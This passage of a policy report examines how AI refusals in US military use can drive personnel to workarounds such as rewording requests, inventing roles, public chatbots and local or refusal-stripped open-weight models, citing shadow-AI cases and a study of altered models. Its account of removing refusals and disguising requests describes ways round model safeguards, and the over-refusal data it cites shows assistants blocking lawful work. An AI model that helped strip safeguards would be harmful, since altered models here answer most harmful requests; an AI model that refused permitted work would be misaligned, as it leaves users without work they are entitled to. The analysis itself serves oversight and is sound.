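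Some requests also have almost no chance of getting through, however often the user repeats them. The runtime filter stopped 18 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's mission-analysis briefs overall, but it stopped all five attempts at one scenario. If each attempt had independently carried the same 18 percent risk, a given scenario would have been stopped all five times only about once in 5,000 (0.18⁵). The filter was evidently reacting to something in that scenario.

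Rewording can instead raise the chance of an answer, because a user may learn from each refusal what triggered it or hear from colleagues what worked for them. The table shows the chance of at least one answer under four simplified assumptions, all of which give 5 percent on the first attempt.

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given request always gets the same result | 5% | 5% | 5% |
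| Half of requests never succeed; the rest succeed 10% of the time | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| All attempts are independent | 5% | 19% | 40% |
| The chance rises by five points with each attempt | 5% | 42% | 97% |

A tester who tried each request once would report the same figure in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, the tester would have to repeat the requests, in both continuing and new conversations, and let people reword them as they would at work.

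## When do personnel switch to unapproved tools?

An officer whose AI assistant keeps refusing a question may put it to a different one, such as a public chatbot. American defence staff have used AI tools without clearance on several documented occasions. When they or their colleagues explained why, they described the tools as familiar, convenient or better than the alternatives. None of the reports identifies a refusal as the cause, so the link between refusals and switching is an inference.

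### DeepSeek on Pentagon computers

In late January 2025 a new chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek topped Apple's download chart, and Defense Department employees began opening it at work. The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block*, a Bloomberg News story, reports that the employees' computers connected to servers in China for at least two days. The Defense Information Systems Agency moved to block the site late on Tuesday 28 January, after defence officials raised concerns. On Wednesday some employees saw a "Website Blocked" notice, but others could still reach the chatbot.

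Much of this account comes from an unnamed defence official, and the department's IT experts were still working out how many people had used the site. The story gives no motive, but curiosity seems most likely, since the chatbot was that week's most talked-about product. Nothing suggests that staff went there to avoid refusals, and FitzGerald and colleagues did not publish DeepSeek's relatively high answer rate until more than a year later.

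The rules also varied between services. The Navy prohibited any use of DeepSeek and already had guidance against using open-source AI for official work. The Air Force had no guidance on DeepSeek, only limits on what staff could enter into commercial systems without approval. In its June 2024 guidance, the Army warned of privacy and security risks but discouraged outright bans and asked individual commands to develop their own rules. Using DeepSeek therefore clearly broke a service-wide rule in the Navy but not in the Army.

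Some personnel used DeepSeek with permission. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, told Bloomberg that thousands of Defense Department staff reached it through his authorised platform, which did not connect them directly to Chinese servers. Chaillan had a commercial reason to advertise this, but the arrangement shows that knowing someone used DeepSeek is not enough to tell whether they used it properly. Others had downloaded earlier DeepSeek code to their workstations, beginning in autumn 2024. Security teams were not alarmed at the time because they had not recognised the connection to China.

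### Public chatbots for everyday paperwork

Troops who spoke to DefenseScoop in December 2025, just after GenAI.mil opened, described a more routine use of commercial models. Sources said personnel had already been using them for awards packages, emails, memorandums, performance reviews and orders. Several of the troops served in line units, which carry out a service's main operational work. Some of them or their peers had never used a military AI tool, or had used only public chatbots for administrative tasks. One infantry corporal had used only commercial models before GenAI.mil.

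These were anonymous interviews with a few people, some of whom described what their colleagues did. They show that the practice existed but not how common it was.

Refusals probably don't explain this use, because assistants have little reason to refuse to draft an award citation. More likely, personnel are familiar with the unapproved tools or don't know about the approved ones. Sources told DefenseScoop that heavy advertising had made GenAI.mil better known than its predecessors. Most of the workforce had never tried NIPRGPT, one of those predecessors.

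Personnel may not adopt an approved tool even when they have one. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force line unit decided not to use GenAI.mil until someone explained which tasks it was for. A reservist found its training plans acceptable but generic and lacking doctrinal terms. A defence official said people were "furious" that it could do less than NIPRGPT. Users with complaints like these could go back to a public chatbot, although none of the people interviewed reported switching for that reason.

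A permitted tool can also become unauthorised while personnel are still using it. In June 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) told Coast Guard members that a new Department of Homeland Security policy no longer let them use commercial tools such as ChatGPT for work, and that they were to choose from three federal tools instead. A member who missed the announcement and kept using a commercial tool would have moved from permitted use to shadow AI.

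### The order to give up Claude

In March 2026 the Defense Department withdrew its approval of Anthropic's Claude, a tool that many of its staff preferred. Claude had been the first AI model cleared for classified military networks. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two days later the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

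The dispute was about Anthropic's usage policy, not about refusals military users had encountered. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not enforce it through the software or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, included a monitor that scored each prompt for risk but could not block anything. The model could still have refused requests because of its training.

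In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March, a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were using it to build workflows, or series of automated tasks. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. An IT contractor called Claude the best model available and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The contractor added that the department's IT staff hated the replacement order because they had finally made operators comfortable with AI.

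One official said other staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some had gone back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel. People who lose a preferred tool may therefore do without a replacement.

Personnel who delayed giving up Claude were not necessarily using shadow AI, because the order allowed for a phase-out. A Pentagon analyst who used Claude in April could still have been using an approved tool. The same use would have become unauthorised once the clearance ended, but interviews from March cannot show whether anyone continued that long. The official who most openly planned to delay was the chief information officer of an unnamed federal agency, which may not have been part of the Defense Department.

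That official expected the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Waiting was reasonable because the order's legal position was unsettled for months. The department had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. A California court suspended one in March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. According to MeriTalk, this left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but able to work with other agencies, while defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

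On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation before her court. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on military AI, though the department remained free to choose its own vendors. On 25 September the appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the parallel designation, letting the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

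Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". In effect, the department feared that Anthropic might later build in refusals. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic could not alter a model once the department had deployed it. The company would have to supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving it. Those tests could reveal an increase in refusals only if they included lawful military requests.

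The Pentagon's ban remains in force while Anthropic seeks further review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

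The removal seems largely complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department was close to moving its classified work to other models. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including for the intelligence analysis it had done with Claude through Maven, a targeting and analysis system from the contractor Palantir.

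*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations. Sankar had an interest in reassuring a major customer, and individual users could be dissatisfied even if operations were unaffected. Still, the change took about seven months, whereas one contractor had told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18. Anyone still using Claude for Pentagon work is probably doing so without approval.

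### Would a refusal lead someone to switch?

The best-documented refusals inside the US government led to a fix. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's account that it worked promptly with the government and other companies to make the model suitable for the agency's mission. The judge found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. But the court's order does not describe what staff did while they waited, and some may have taken their questions elsewhere.

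Reporters in the military cases were investigating a security lapse, a platform launch and an order to remove a product, so they had no particular reason to ask about refusals. A user who left an assistant because it kept refusing might also describe the replacement as "better", so what sounds like a complaint about performance can actually be about refusals.

Switching after a refusal is also hard to detect. The approved tool's log might contain the refusal, but the next request might go through a personal phone. Civilian data have the same gap. Kireyev could not tell how many of the people who stopped writing after a refusal had switched to another chatbot.

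The military cases show that some staff use unapproved tools without being refused first. People who already write memorandums with a public chatbot on their phones need little encouragement to use it again. A refusal shortly before a deadline would give them a stronger reason than curiosity or habit. Switching after refusals is therefore plausible, particularly among people whose jobs involve many of the requests that models refuse.

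Other factors may reduce switching to unapproved tools. Since August 2026, a user refused by one model on GenAI.mil has been able to try two others without leaving the platform. Some users will do the task by hand, as the staff who returned to Excel did, and others will worry about being caught.

The Defense Department could test whether refusals lead personnel to switch to unapproved tools by comparing what users do after refusals with what they do after answers to similar requests. If a visit to a public chatbot followed 60 of 1,000 refusals and 40 of 1,000 answers, about 40 of the 60 visits after refusals would probably have happened anyway, and the refusals would account for the other 20.

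A department that counted only the 60 visits would attribute three times as much switching to refusals as they caused. Counting only visits from government computers could lead it to underestimate that switching, because it would miss anyone who used a phone. Asking people would help fill that gap, though they might not admit to breaking a rule unless their answers were anonymous.

### The shadow AI bulletin

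Security officials worry about unapproved tools whatever reason personnel have for using them. In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets companies for classified work, issued a bulletin about shadow AI. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* summarises its warning that unauthorised tools could leak data and create other security risks.

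The bulletin covers outside chatbots and unevaluated AI features inside government software. Unlike an outside chatbot, which a user has to choose to open, an unevaluated feature can appear unrequested, for example as a new button in a word processor for summarising the open document. The user may reasonably assume that approval of the word processor covers the button.

A refusal could lead someone to use an AI feature built into other software without intending to avoid oversight. If GenAI.mil declined to summarise a report on weapons effects, the user might click the summarise button in the program where the report was already open, and might not think of it as a different AI system.

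Users may not know which features are active, even in an approved tool. A defence official told DefenseScoop that Gemini on GenAI.mil appeared to draw on stored web content by default. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy" and said the average user would not know to look for the setting that turned it off. Google said the product used a method of retrieving source material but did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions. The feature belonged to an approved tool, so this was not shadow AI, but it suggests that telling personnel to use only evaluated features will achieve little unless someone shows them which features have been evaluated.

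NOTUS also reports that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess the cybersecurity risks of both authorised and unauthorised AI software, but it does not name the law. The assessment could establish which tools people use and what data they expose. It would not necessarily cover why people chose them, and without those reasons the Pentagon could not tell whether fewer refusals would reduce unauthorised use.

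### What leaves military control

When a user retypes a refused request into a public chatbot, the text goes to a company with which the military may have no agreement about that data. The artillery officer's question about fragments reveals little on its own, since the answer is in a manual. But adding the unit, place and date of the exercise gives the company part of the plan, and uploading the draft for context gives it all of the plan.

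After a refusal, a user may disclose more to a second assistant, explaining the purpose of the request in detail so that it does not refuse as well. Refused requests also tend to concern weapons, tactics and security weaknesses, which are more sensitive than most of the paperwork that troops described to DefenseScoop. Even if only a small share of unapproved use follows refusals, that share could include some of the most damaging disclosures. This is an inference from the kinds of requests that models refuse, not from evidence of actual leaks.

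Unlike GenAI.mil, a public chatbot is not cleared to hold controlled unclassified information. Someone who copies a paragraph that was permitted on GenAI.mil into a public chatbot can therefore cause a data spillage, the term for putting information on a system not cleared to hold it. The consequences are more serious for someone refused on a classified network. These networks are separate from the public internet, so the person would have to carry the request to another device from memory or notes.

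The important difference between the approved and unapproved routes is who holds the data, since the model may be the same on both. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China under Chinese law, and the policy covered employees who visited its website. Staff who used a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage did not connect to DeepSeek's servers in China. With Claude, the department's own deployment prevented Anthropic from seeing its prompts. An analyst who lost access to that deployment and switched to a personal Claude account would have given Anthropic text it could not previously see.

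The government can read much of what users write on military systems. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* told users that their interactions were not private, that the government routinely monitored communications on the system, and that it could inspect and seize stored data at any time. These powers help investigators, but they may also discourage people from asking awkward questions on these systems. A public chatbot can feel more private because superiors cannot read the conversation, although the chatbot's operator may be able to.

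Permission to use a public tool does not remove the risk to data. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala used ChatGPT for work while he was acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect federal networks. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) presents this as an example of how convenient chatbots are, and quotes the agency as saying that he had a temporary exception from its block on the service. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*, citing Politico, says the uploads triggered security alerts and an internal review.

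The alerts came from software designed to catch outgoing government material. A soldier who types a request into a personal phone would normally bypass any such software on the department's network, so the department might learn of the disclosure only if the soldier reported it or the text surfaced elsewhere.

Small disclosures can also add up. If three users in the same unit ask about a shell, road conditions and fuel in the same week, anyone who holds all three questions could work out that an exercise is near and roughly where it will take place, even though each question may look harmless alone. The users would not have seen each other's questions, so none of them could have judged the combined risk.

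The department also cannot easily undo a disclosure. It can block a website within days, as it did with DeepSeek, but the block did not retrieve anything employees had already sent to servers in China.

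## What changes when personnel use open-weight models or models altered not to refuse?

If the officer runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the question about shell fragments never reaches an outside company. The model also needs no network connection or account. Some local use is official, because armed forces have their own reasons for wanting such models. Riskier cases include an official model that developers have altered to refuse less, or a model that someone downloads privately.

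### What a user gains and the organisation loses

An open-weight model is a file of numbers called parameters, and the file's size largely determines which computers can run it. When parameters are compressed to half a byte each, which is common, 20 billion of them take up 10 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a good laptop. A trillion would take up 500 gigabytes. Someone with only a laptop therefore has to choose a small model, which will generally contain less knowledge than the commercial models on GenAI.mil.

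The clearest gain from open-weight models is that personnel can use them without a connection. Nextgov reported that OpenAI has said ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs connectivity and computing power. Privacy is another attraction. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), officials from OpenAI, Scale AI and US European Command discuss tools that could run on local computers and stay safe from spying.

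A model run locally can still refuse, because its safety tuning is part of the file. Running it locally removes only the filters on the vendor's servers. When FitzGerald and colleagues put the veterans' questions to NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 30B, it refused 66.8 percent of them and returned blank replies to another 4.2 percent, probably because of a filter on the Amazon service that hosted it. A local copy would avoid those blanks but would still refuse about two-thirds of the questions. EdgeRunner 20B, which the team ran itself, refused nearly all of them. A user who wants a local model to answer such questions has to choose one that refuses less or find an altered version.

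The organisation can lose central control of the model as well as its refusals. The operator of a central service has one log, can correct the model for everyone at once, and can switch it off. When copies run on separate machines, logging, correction and shutdown depend on whoever controls each machine. If a model turns out to give a wrong safety distance, a central operator can warn the people who asked about it, but nobody can do that for users of unlisted copies.

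Central logs also help developers improve a model. The Army's AI Integration Center and EdgeRunner AI used 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations, with 17.7 million messages, to tune a new model, EdgeRunner-Camo. According to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, they first removed personal information, non-military questions and questions that needed outside tools. If personnel move to local copies that send nothing back, developers won't have these conversations to tune the next version or see which questions the model refused.

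An official operator can avoid most of these losses by running the model on military servers and keeping its own logs. The vendor then can't see how the model is used, but that can also be true of a closed model, as it was of the department's version of Claude. Open weights also give the operator some extra control. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the performance of closed models has drifted over time and that access to the weights helps engineers diagnose faults. Such access also lets the department hire a different contractor to maintain the system. When someone runs the model on a private laptop, nobody takes over the vendor's oversight.

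### Open-weight models in official use

The three products on GenAI.mil are closed models, so official use of open-weight models happens elsewhere. The best-documented examples come from EdgeRunner AI, which builds at least some of its models from other companies' open-weight ones.

In April 2026, EdgeRunner AI won a Space Force contract to put its platform into a cloud environment for sensitive unclassified data over six months, to help with buying equipment and services (EdgeRunner AI, *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*, 2026). In June, *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reported that the company's AI had gained access to secret US military data.

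EdgeRunner-Camo followed in August. *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, a company statement reprinted by Intelligence Community News, describes it as a model for local use that makes up to 37 percent fewer errors on six new Army tests. The partners created those tests themselves, and the statement describes deployment as a future step.

These accounts do not establish which model personnel get. This matters because EdgeRunner 20B refused the veterans' questions nearly three times as often as EdgeRunner Medium, the company's Mistral-based model. A user who knows only that a tool comes from EdgeRunner AI can't predict how often it will refuse.

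Larger suppliers have also reached agreements that probably involve open-weight models. In May 2026 the War Department announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks. The announcement named no models, but TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's agreement centres on the company's open Nemotron models. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes Reflection, another of the eight, as a startup that makes open-source AI. In October, *The U.S. has a new horse in the race* (Nusca, 2026) still presented Reflection as a new contender, so the May agreement is poor evidence that Reflection's models were already in wide military use.

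Other announcements show only that agencies can obtain open models. Amazon's cloud service for US government customers began offering OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Nemotron in April 2026 (AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). In June, Palantir announced that it would bring Nemotron into government systems not connected to unsecured networks (NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*). The CSIS brief recommended that the Defense Department collect data on where its systems use open models. No public list of adopted models is known, so any count would be a guess.

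China's armed forces have also taken an interest in open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. The researchers did not say whether it had entered service. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them on a file anyone could download. In October 2025 Reuters found references to DeepSeek in procurement notices from Chinese military bodies. Such notices show what a force wants to buy, which may differ from what its troops use.

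### What alteration does to a model's other abilities

FitzGerald and colleagues altered EdgeRunner 20B to refuse less and measured what else changed. They tested 24 versions, altered to different degrees, on military subjects and on general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The version they highlight answered 69.5 percent of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0 percent for the original, and its scores on the military tests fell by an average of 2 percent.

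All these losses are relative to the original score, so a model that had answered 70 of 100 test questions correctly would get about 60 right after a 14 percent loss. The table shows how the losses grew as the team altered the model more heavily, with the heaviest alteration in the last row.

| Veterans' questions answered | Average change on military tests | Human resources test | C-130 aircraft test | One combat medicine test |
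|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −4.0% | −3.6% | −0.1% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −11.5% | −16.2% | +0.1% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −28.0% | −24.0% | −12.2% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −46.0% | −45.5% | −35.4% |

No version of the model answered more than 93.1 percent of the veterans' questions. Altering the model beyond that point made it worse at its other tasks and less likely to answer.

The change in scores varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. In the table, at an answer rate of 79.6 percent, the combat medicine score had hardly changed, while the score on the C-130, a transport aircraft, had dropped by 16.2 percent. Human resources had one of the largest drops, although a model has little reason to refuse questions about it. A personnel clerk who never had a problem with refusals could therefore get worse answers from an altered model.

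Even the version with the 2 percent average loss did 13 percent worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. But the team found no statistically significant loss on grade-school arithmetic at any level of alteration. The artillery officer therefore could not assume that an answer with correct arithmetic was otherwise sound.

Users would have trouble noticing the damage. The team read through cases that the original model got right and a heavily altered one got wrong, and found no major pattern. The altered model's reasoning was as long as the original's but more often wrong. A wrong distance with a full explanation would look correct to the artillery officer.

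The team also tested a publicly available altered version of Google's Gemma 3 12B. It answered 95.5 percent of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8 percent. Its scores on the general tests fell by an average of 12.3 percent, and by 27.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Arithmetic scores fell by 18.2 percent, though they had held up in EdgeRunner 20B, so results for one altered model are a poor guide to another.

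A common check had suggested that the Gemma model was almost unchanged. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to possible next words. If the original gives word *w* the probability *P*(*w*) and the altered version gives it *Q*(*w*), the divergence is

Σ *P*(*w*) × log(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)),

where the sum runs over all possible words. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. The altered Gemma scored only 0.10. The highlighted version of EdgeRunner 20B scored 0.43, which suggests a larger change, yet its average loss on the general tests was just 2.3 percent.

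One possible explanation is that small drops in accuracy add up over a long chain of reasoning. If each of 50 steps has a 99.5 percent chance of being right, the whole chain is right about 78 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that falls to about 61 percent. The check may also miss damage because it uses a sample of ordinary prompts, which may not resemble hard science questions. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test either explanation.

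An altered model needs its own testing. EdgeRunner AI reported that the original EdgeRunner 20B matched or exceeded GPT-5 on four military test sets in most settings. Those results do not carry over to the altered versions, even though they have the same name and size and write in much the same way.

### Is the trade worthwhile?

Whether switching to an altered model helps depends on how many of a user's requests are hard. The headquarters in the earlier example has 20 hard requests in every 1,000. If the original EdgeRunner 20B handles 80 percent of the other 980 correctly, it gets 784 right. Switching to the highlighted version would produce about 13 more answers to hard requests (20 × 0.665) and about 16 fewer correct answers to the rest (784 × 0.02). The version that answered 93.1 percent would produce 18 more answers to hard requests and 112 fewer correct answers to the rest.

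A bomb disposal specialist might send 400 hard requests in every 1,000. For that person, the highlighted version would add 266 answers and lose about ten.

This calculation assumes that the losses on tests carry over to everyday work. It also favors the altered model by counting every new answer to a hard question as useful, and it treats a wrong answer as no worse than a refusal. Even so, it suggests that giving everyone an altered model would be a mistake, though a few specialists might benefit.

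Those specialists could instead choose a different starting model. EdgeRunner Medium, without this kind of alteration, came within about six points of the highlighted version's answer rate, so switching models may achieve most of the gain.

Alteration also weakened refusals that an armed force might want to keep, because it did not distinguish soldiers' legitimate questions from requests for help with crimes. On a separate set of harmful requests with no military purpose, the most lightly altered version refused 95 percent, the highlighted version refused 57 percent, and the version that answered 93.1 percent of the veterans' questions refused 10 percent.

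FitzGerald and colleagues call alteration a stopgap. They consider the losses needed for very high answer rates unacceptable, and argue that developers should build military models from the ground up, leaving out the training examples that teach a model to refuse military questions but keeping many other safety behaviours. This advice suits EdgeRunner AI's business, and the study did not include a model built this way. The evidence that alteration damages models is easier to trust than the proposed remedy, especially for Gemma, because outsiders can repeat the general tests on both the original and altered versions.

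There is no public evidence that the US military has fielded the altered EdgeRunner 20B. The closest known product is Defense Llama, Scale AI's retrained version of an open-weight model. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the models for GenAI.mil are also modified versions of public ones. Those modifications may concern security or data handling and have no effect on refusals.

### Private copies

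No known public report documents a service member using a privately downloaded model, altered or not, for official work. In the nearest case, Defense Department employees downloaded DeepSeek code to their workstations. The published account does not establish what they did with it or whether any of them were trying to avoid refusals.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that private copies are uncommon, because a local model requires no account and can run without any network traffic once the user has the file. Another reason to expect them to be uncommon is that finding a suitable model and getting it to run takes longer than opening a public chatbot, and the artillery officer has only an hour. But someone who meets refusals every day has more reason to set up a local model in advance.

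Users might also want a private model for reasons unrelated to refusals. In September 2026 an unnamed US official told Vincent that they paid for Claude and used it on a home computer, where they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the assistant to an email inbox. Claude runs on outside servers, but a capable local model could offer the same freedom.

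The line between official and private use is not always clear. In September 2025, EdgeRunner AI offered Defense Department users free access to a test version of its platform, including a small model that runs on consumer laptops without the internet (EdgeRunner AI, 2025). A soldier could reasonably take that offer as a sign of approval. But a vendor can't clear its own product for military data, so the soldier would still need to know whether a military authority had cleared it for such data on that laptop.

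Keeping the text on a personal laptop doesn't make it secure. Pasting controlled unclassified information into a model there would still be a data spillage, and anyone who stole the laptop might be able to read it. The model file is also a risk, because strangers produce many of the altered versions in circulation, and a user cannot easily tell what else they changed or whether they tested the result.

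If the safety distance later proved wrong, an investigator would need the laptop, the exact model file, the settings and the wording of the question to reconstruct how the officer got it. Even then, the model might not repeat its answer. If the officer had deleted the model file and kept no copy of the exchange, the investigator might have only the number in the exercise plan to examine.

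## How do workarounds undo configuration control?

To trace the source of a wrong safety distance, an investigator needs to know which system produced it and whether anyone had tested that system. For an approved tool, both facts should appear in the baseline configuration, the recorded set of components and settings that an organisation tested and approved. Configuration control requires every change to the baseline to be reviewed, retested and recorded. Using a private model on a laptop replaces the whole baseline, while disguising a request changes none of the components but uses the assistant in conditions it wasn't tested for.

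### What a baseline contains

US federal agencies take their definition of a baseline from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CM-2 Baseline Configuration*, which reproduces NIST's guidance, describes baselines as "documented, formally reviewed, and agreed-upon specifications". They include components, network layout and operational procedures, so a baseline can cover how people use a system as well as what it is made of.

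The catalogue is in its fifth revision, and *Configuration Management (CM)*, a page from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, lists the current edition as version 5.2.0, last modified on 11 May 2026. The controls apply to information systems in general, so each operator has to work out how they apply to an AI assistant. The table shows how they apply to the one the artillery officer uses.

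| Part of the baseline | What the record should specify | What an unrecorded change could do to the artillery answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, not just the product's name | Produce a different distance |
| Operator instructions | The standing text that applies to every conversation | Remove a warning about troops in the open |
| Filters | What they check, and the score at which they block | Block a question that used to get through |
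| Data sources | The manuals or web pages the assistant can search | Supply a figure from an outdated manual |
| Connected tools | Calculators, databases and other software it can operate | Leave it to estimate a figure it used to calculate |
| Permitted users | Who may log in, and with what training | Let someone rely on a figure they cannot judge |
| Permitted tasks | The kinds of work for which people tested it | Extend its use to weapons effects that nobody checked |

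A computer can compare most of these parts with the record, including the identity of the person who logged in, but it cannot easily check what that person is really working on.

The list of permitted tasks is also likely to be the vaguest part. If the list is no more specific than the department's public description of ChatGPT Mil, neither the officer nor a reviewer can tell whether a question about shell fragments is permitted.

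### How an approved change happens

Suppose a maintainer finds that a filter is wrongly blocking artillery questions and wants to raise the score at which it blocks from 0.50 to 0.70. NIST's control on configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires the organisation to have already decided which types of change need control. Changes to this score should be among them, because it determines which answers reach users.

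The maintainer proposes the change and explains the reason for it. Reviewers consider how it would affect security and privacy, and a team tests the new score on a separate copy of the assistant. A sensible test would include legitimate artillery questions, to see whether the change works, and harmful requests, to see what else now gets through.

Someone then has to approve or reject the proposal. NIST's guidance, as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, mentions configuration control boards, which meet to review proposed changes. If the board approves, the maintainer applies the new score, updates the baseline and keeps a record of the decision, so an investigator can later establish which score applied when the officer asked the question. The team also has to watch the live system afterwards, since the test questions may not resemble real ones.

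A new model is a larger change because it can affect every answer. It may alter the risk that an official accepted when granting the authority to operate. If it does, that official has to decide whether the authorization still covers the system. Tests like those Judge Lin described for new versions of Claude would help the official decide.

The defence rules for authorizing systems are changing. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the established procedure. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* described as replacing the older framework.

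The replacement keeps much of the old procedure. A chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* places every step of the older framework in one of five new phases, with assessment under "test" and authorization under "onboard". Carroll (2026) still called the older framework the governing one in *Outpaced*, an August 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Public documents don't establish whether the 2022 instruction remains in force.

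*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in effect since 8 September 2026, keeps the authority to operate and makes officials responsible for issuing and maintaining it for online services. It also requires machine-readable evidence of what all software on the department's networks contains, how developers built it and how secure it is. The instruction favours continuous testing over a single final check, and it requires developers to document each problem that testing reveals and track it until they fix it.

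The instruction requires that an AI system meet measurable performance benchmarks before deployment and that staff keep monitoring them afterwards. This would suit an assistant well, but the requirement appears in a paragraph about using AI to develop software and may not apply to an assistant that drafts exercise plans. The instruction also exempts software built with research and prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. It could be unclear whether that exemption still covers an experimental assistant such as CamoGPT once soldiers rely on it for everyday work.

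None of these steps can be completed in the hour the artillery officer has. Carroll reports that critics call the authorization process slow and duplicative. Slow change control can itself encourage workarounds, because users who don't expect a correction have little reason to wait for one. The rules do allow exceptions to the software instruction, which a military service or defence agency can request through an official portal. An exception might permit the same thing as a workaround, but it leaves a record of the request and the decision.

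### Stricter rules for weapons

Retesting requirements are more explicit for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human action and weapons that engage only targets an operator has chosen. It requires appropriate testing of any change made after a system's initial operational testing, to confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features. A new operating state, such as a new mode, needs its own tests.

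A modified autonomous weapon generally needs a new review by senior officials before formal development, and another before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected surroundings differ substantially from those of the approved version. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* added a notification requirement for these waivers.

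The January 2023 text is the latest publicly known version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, which made the deadline 3 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the update as part of a wider effort to adopt AI faster while keeping fielded systems controllable. The department may have issued a revision without publishing it.

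The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover an assistant on GenAI.mil. Copying the assistant's answer into a fire plan doesn't make the assistant a weapon system. The directive would apply if developers built a language model into a weapon to identify targets or rank them for an operator, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes those functions. CSIS argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. More AI software would then face the directive's retesting rules.

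### What each workaround changes

The four workarounds leave very different amounts of the original testing intact.

| Workaround | Part of the baseline that changed | Who could notice | Test results that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | No component. Misleading wording breaks the assumption that users describe their tasks truthfully | A log reviewer who compares the refused request with the new one | Security tests. Accuracy tests too, if the new wording is honest and the task is permitted |
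| Inventing a setting or role | No component. If the setting is false, so is the recorded task | A log reviewer who recognises the real task behind the story | Security tests, but few tests of accuracy |
| Switching to an unapproved tool | Everything, for that request | Network staff, if the user is on a government computer. Otherwise perhaps only the vendor | None of the approved tool's tests |
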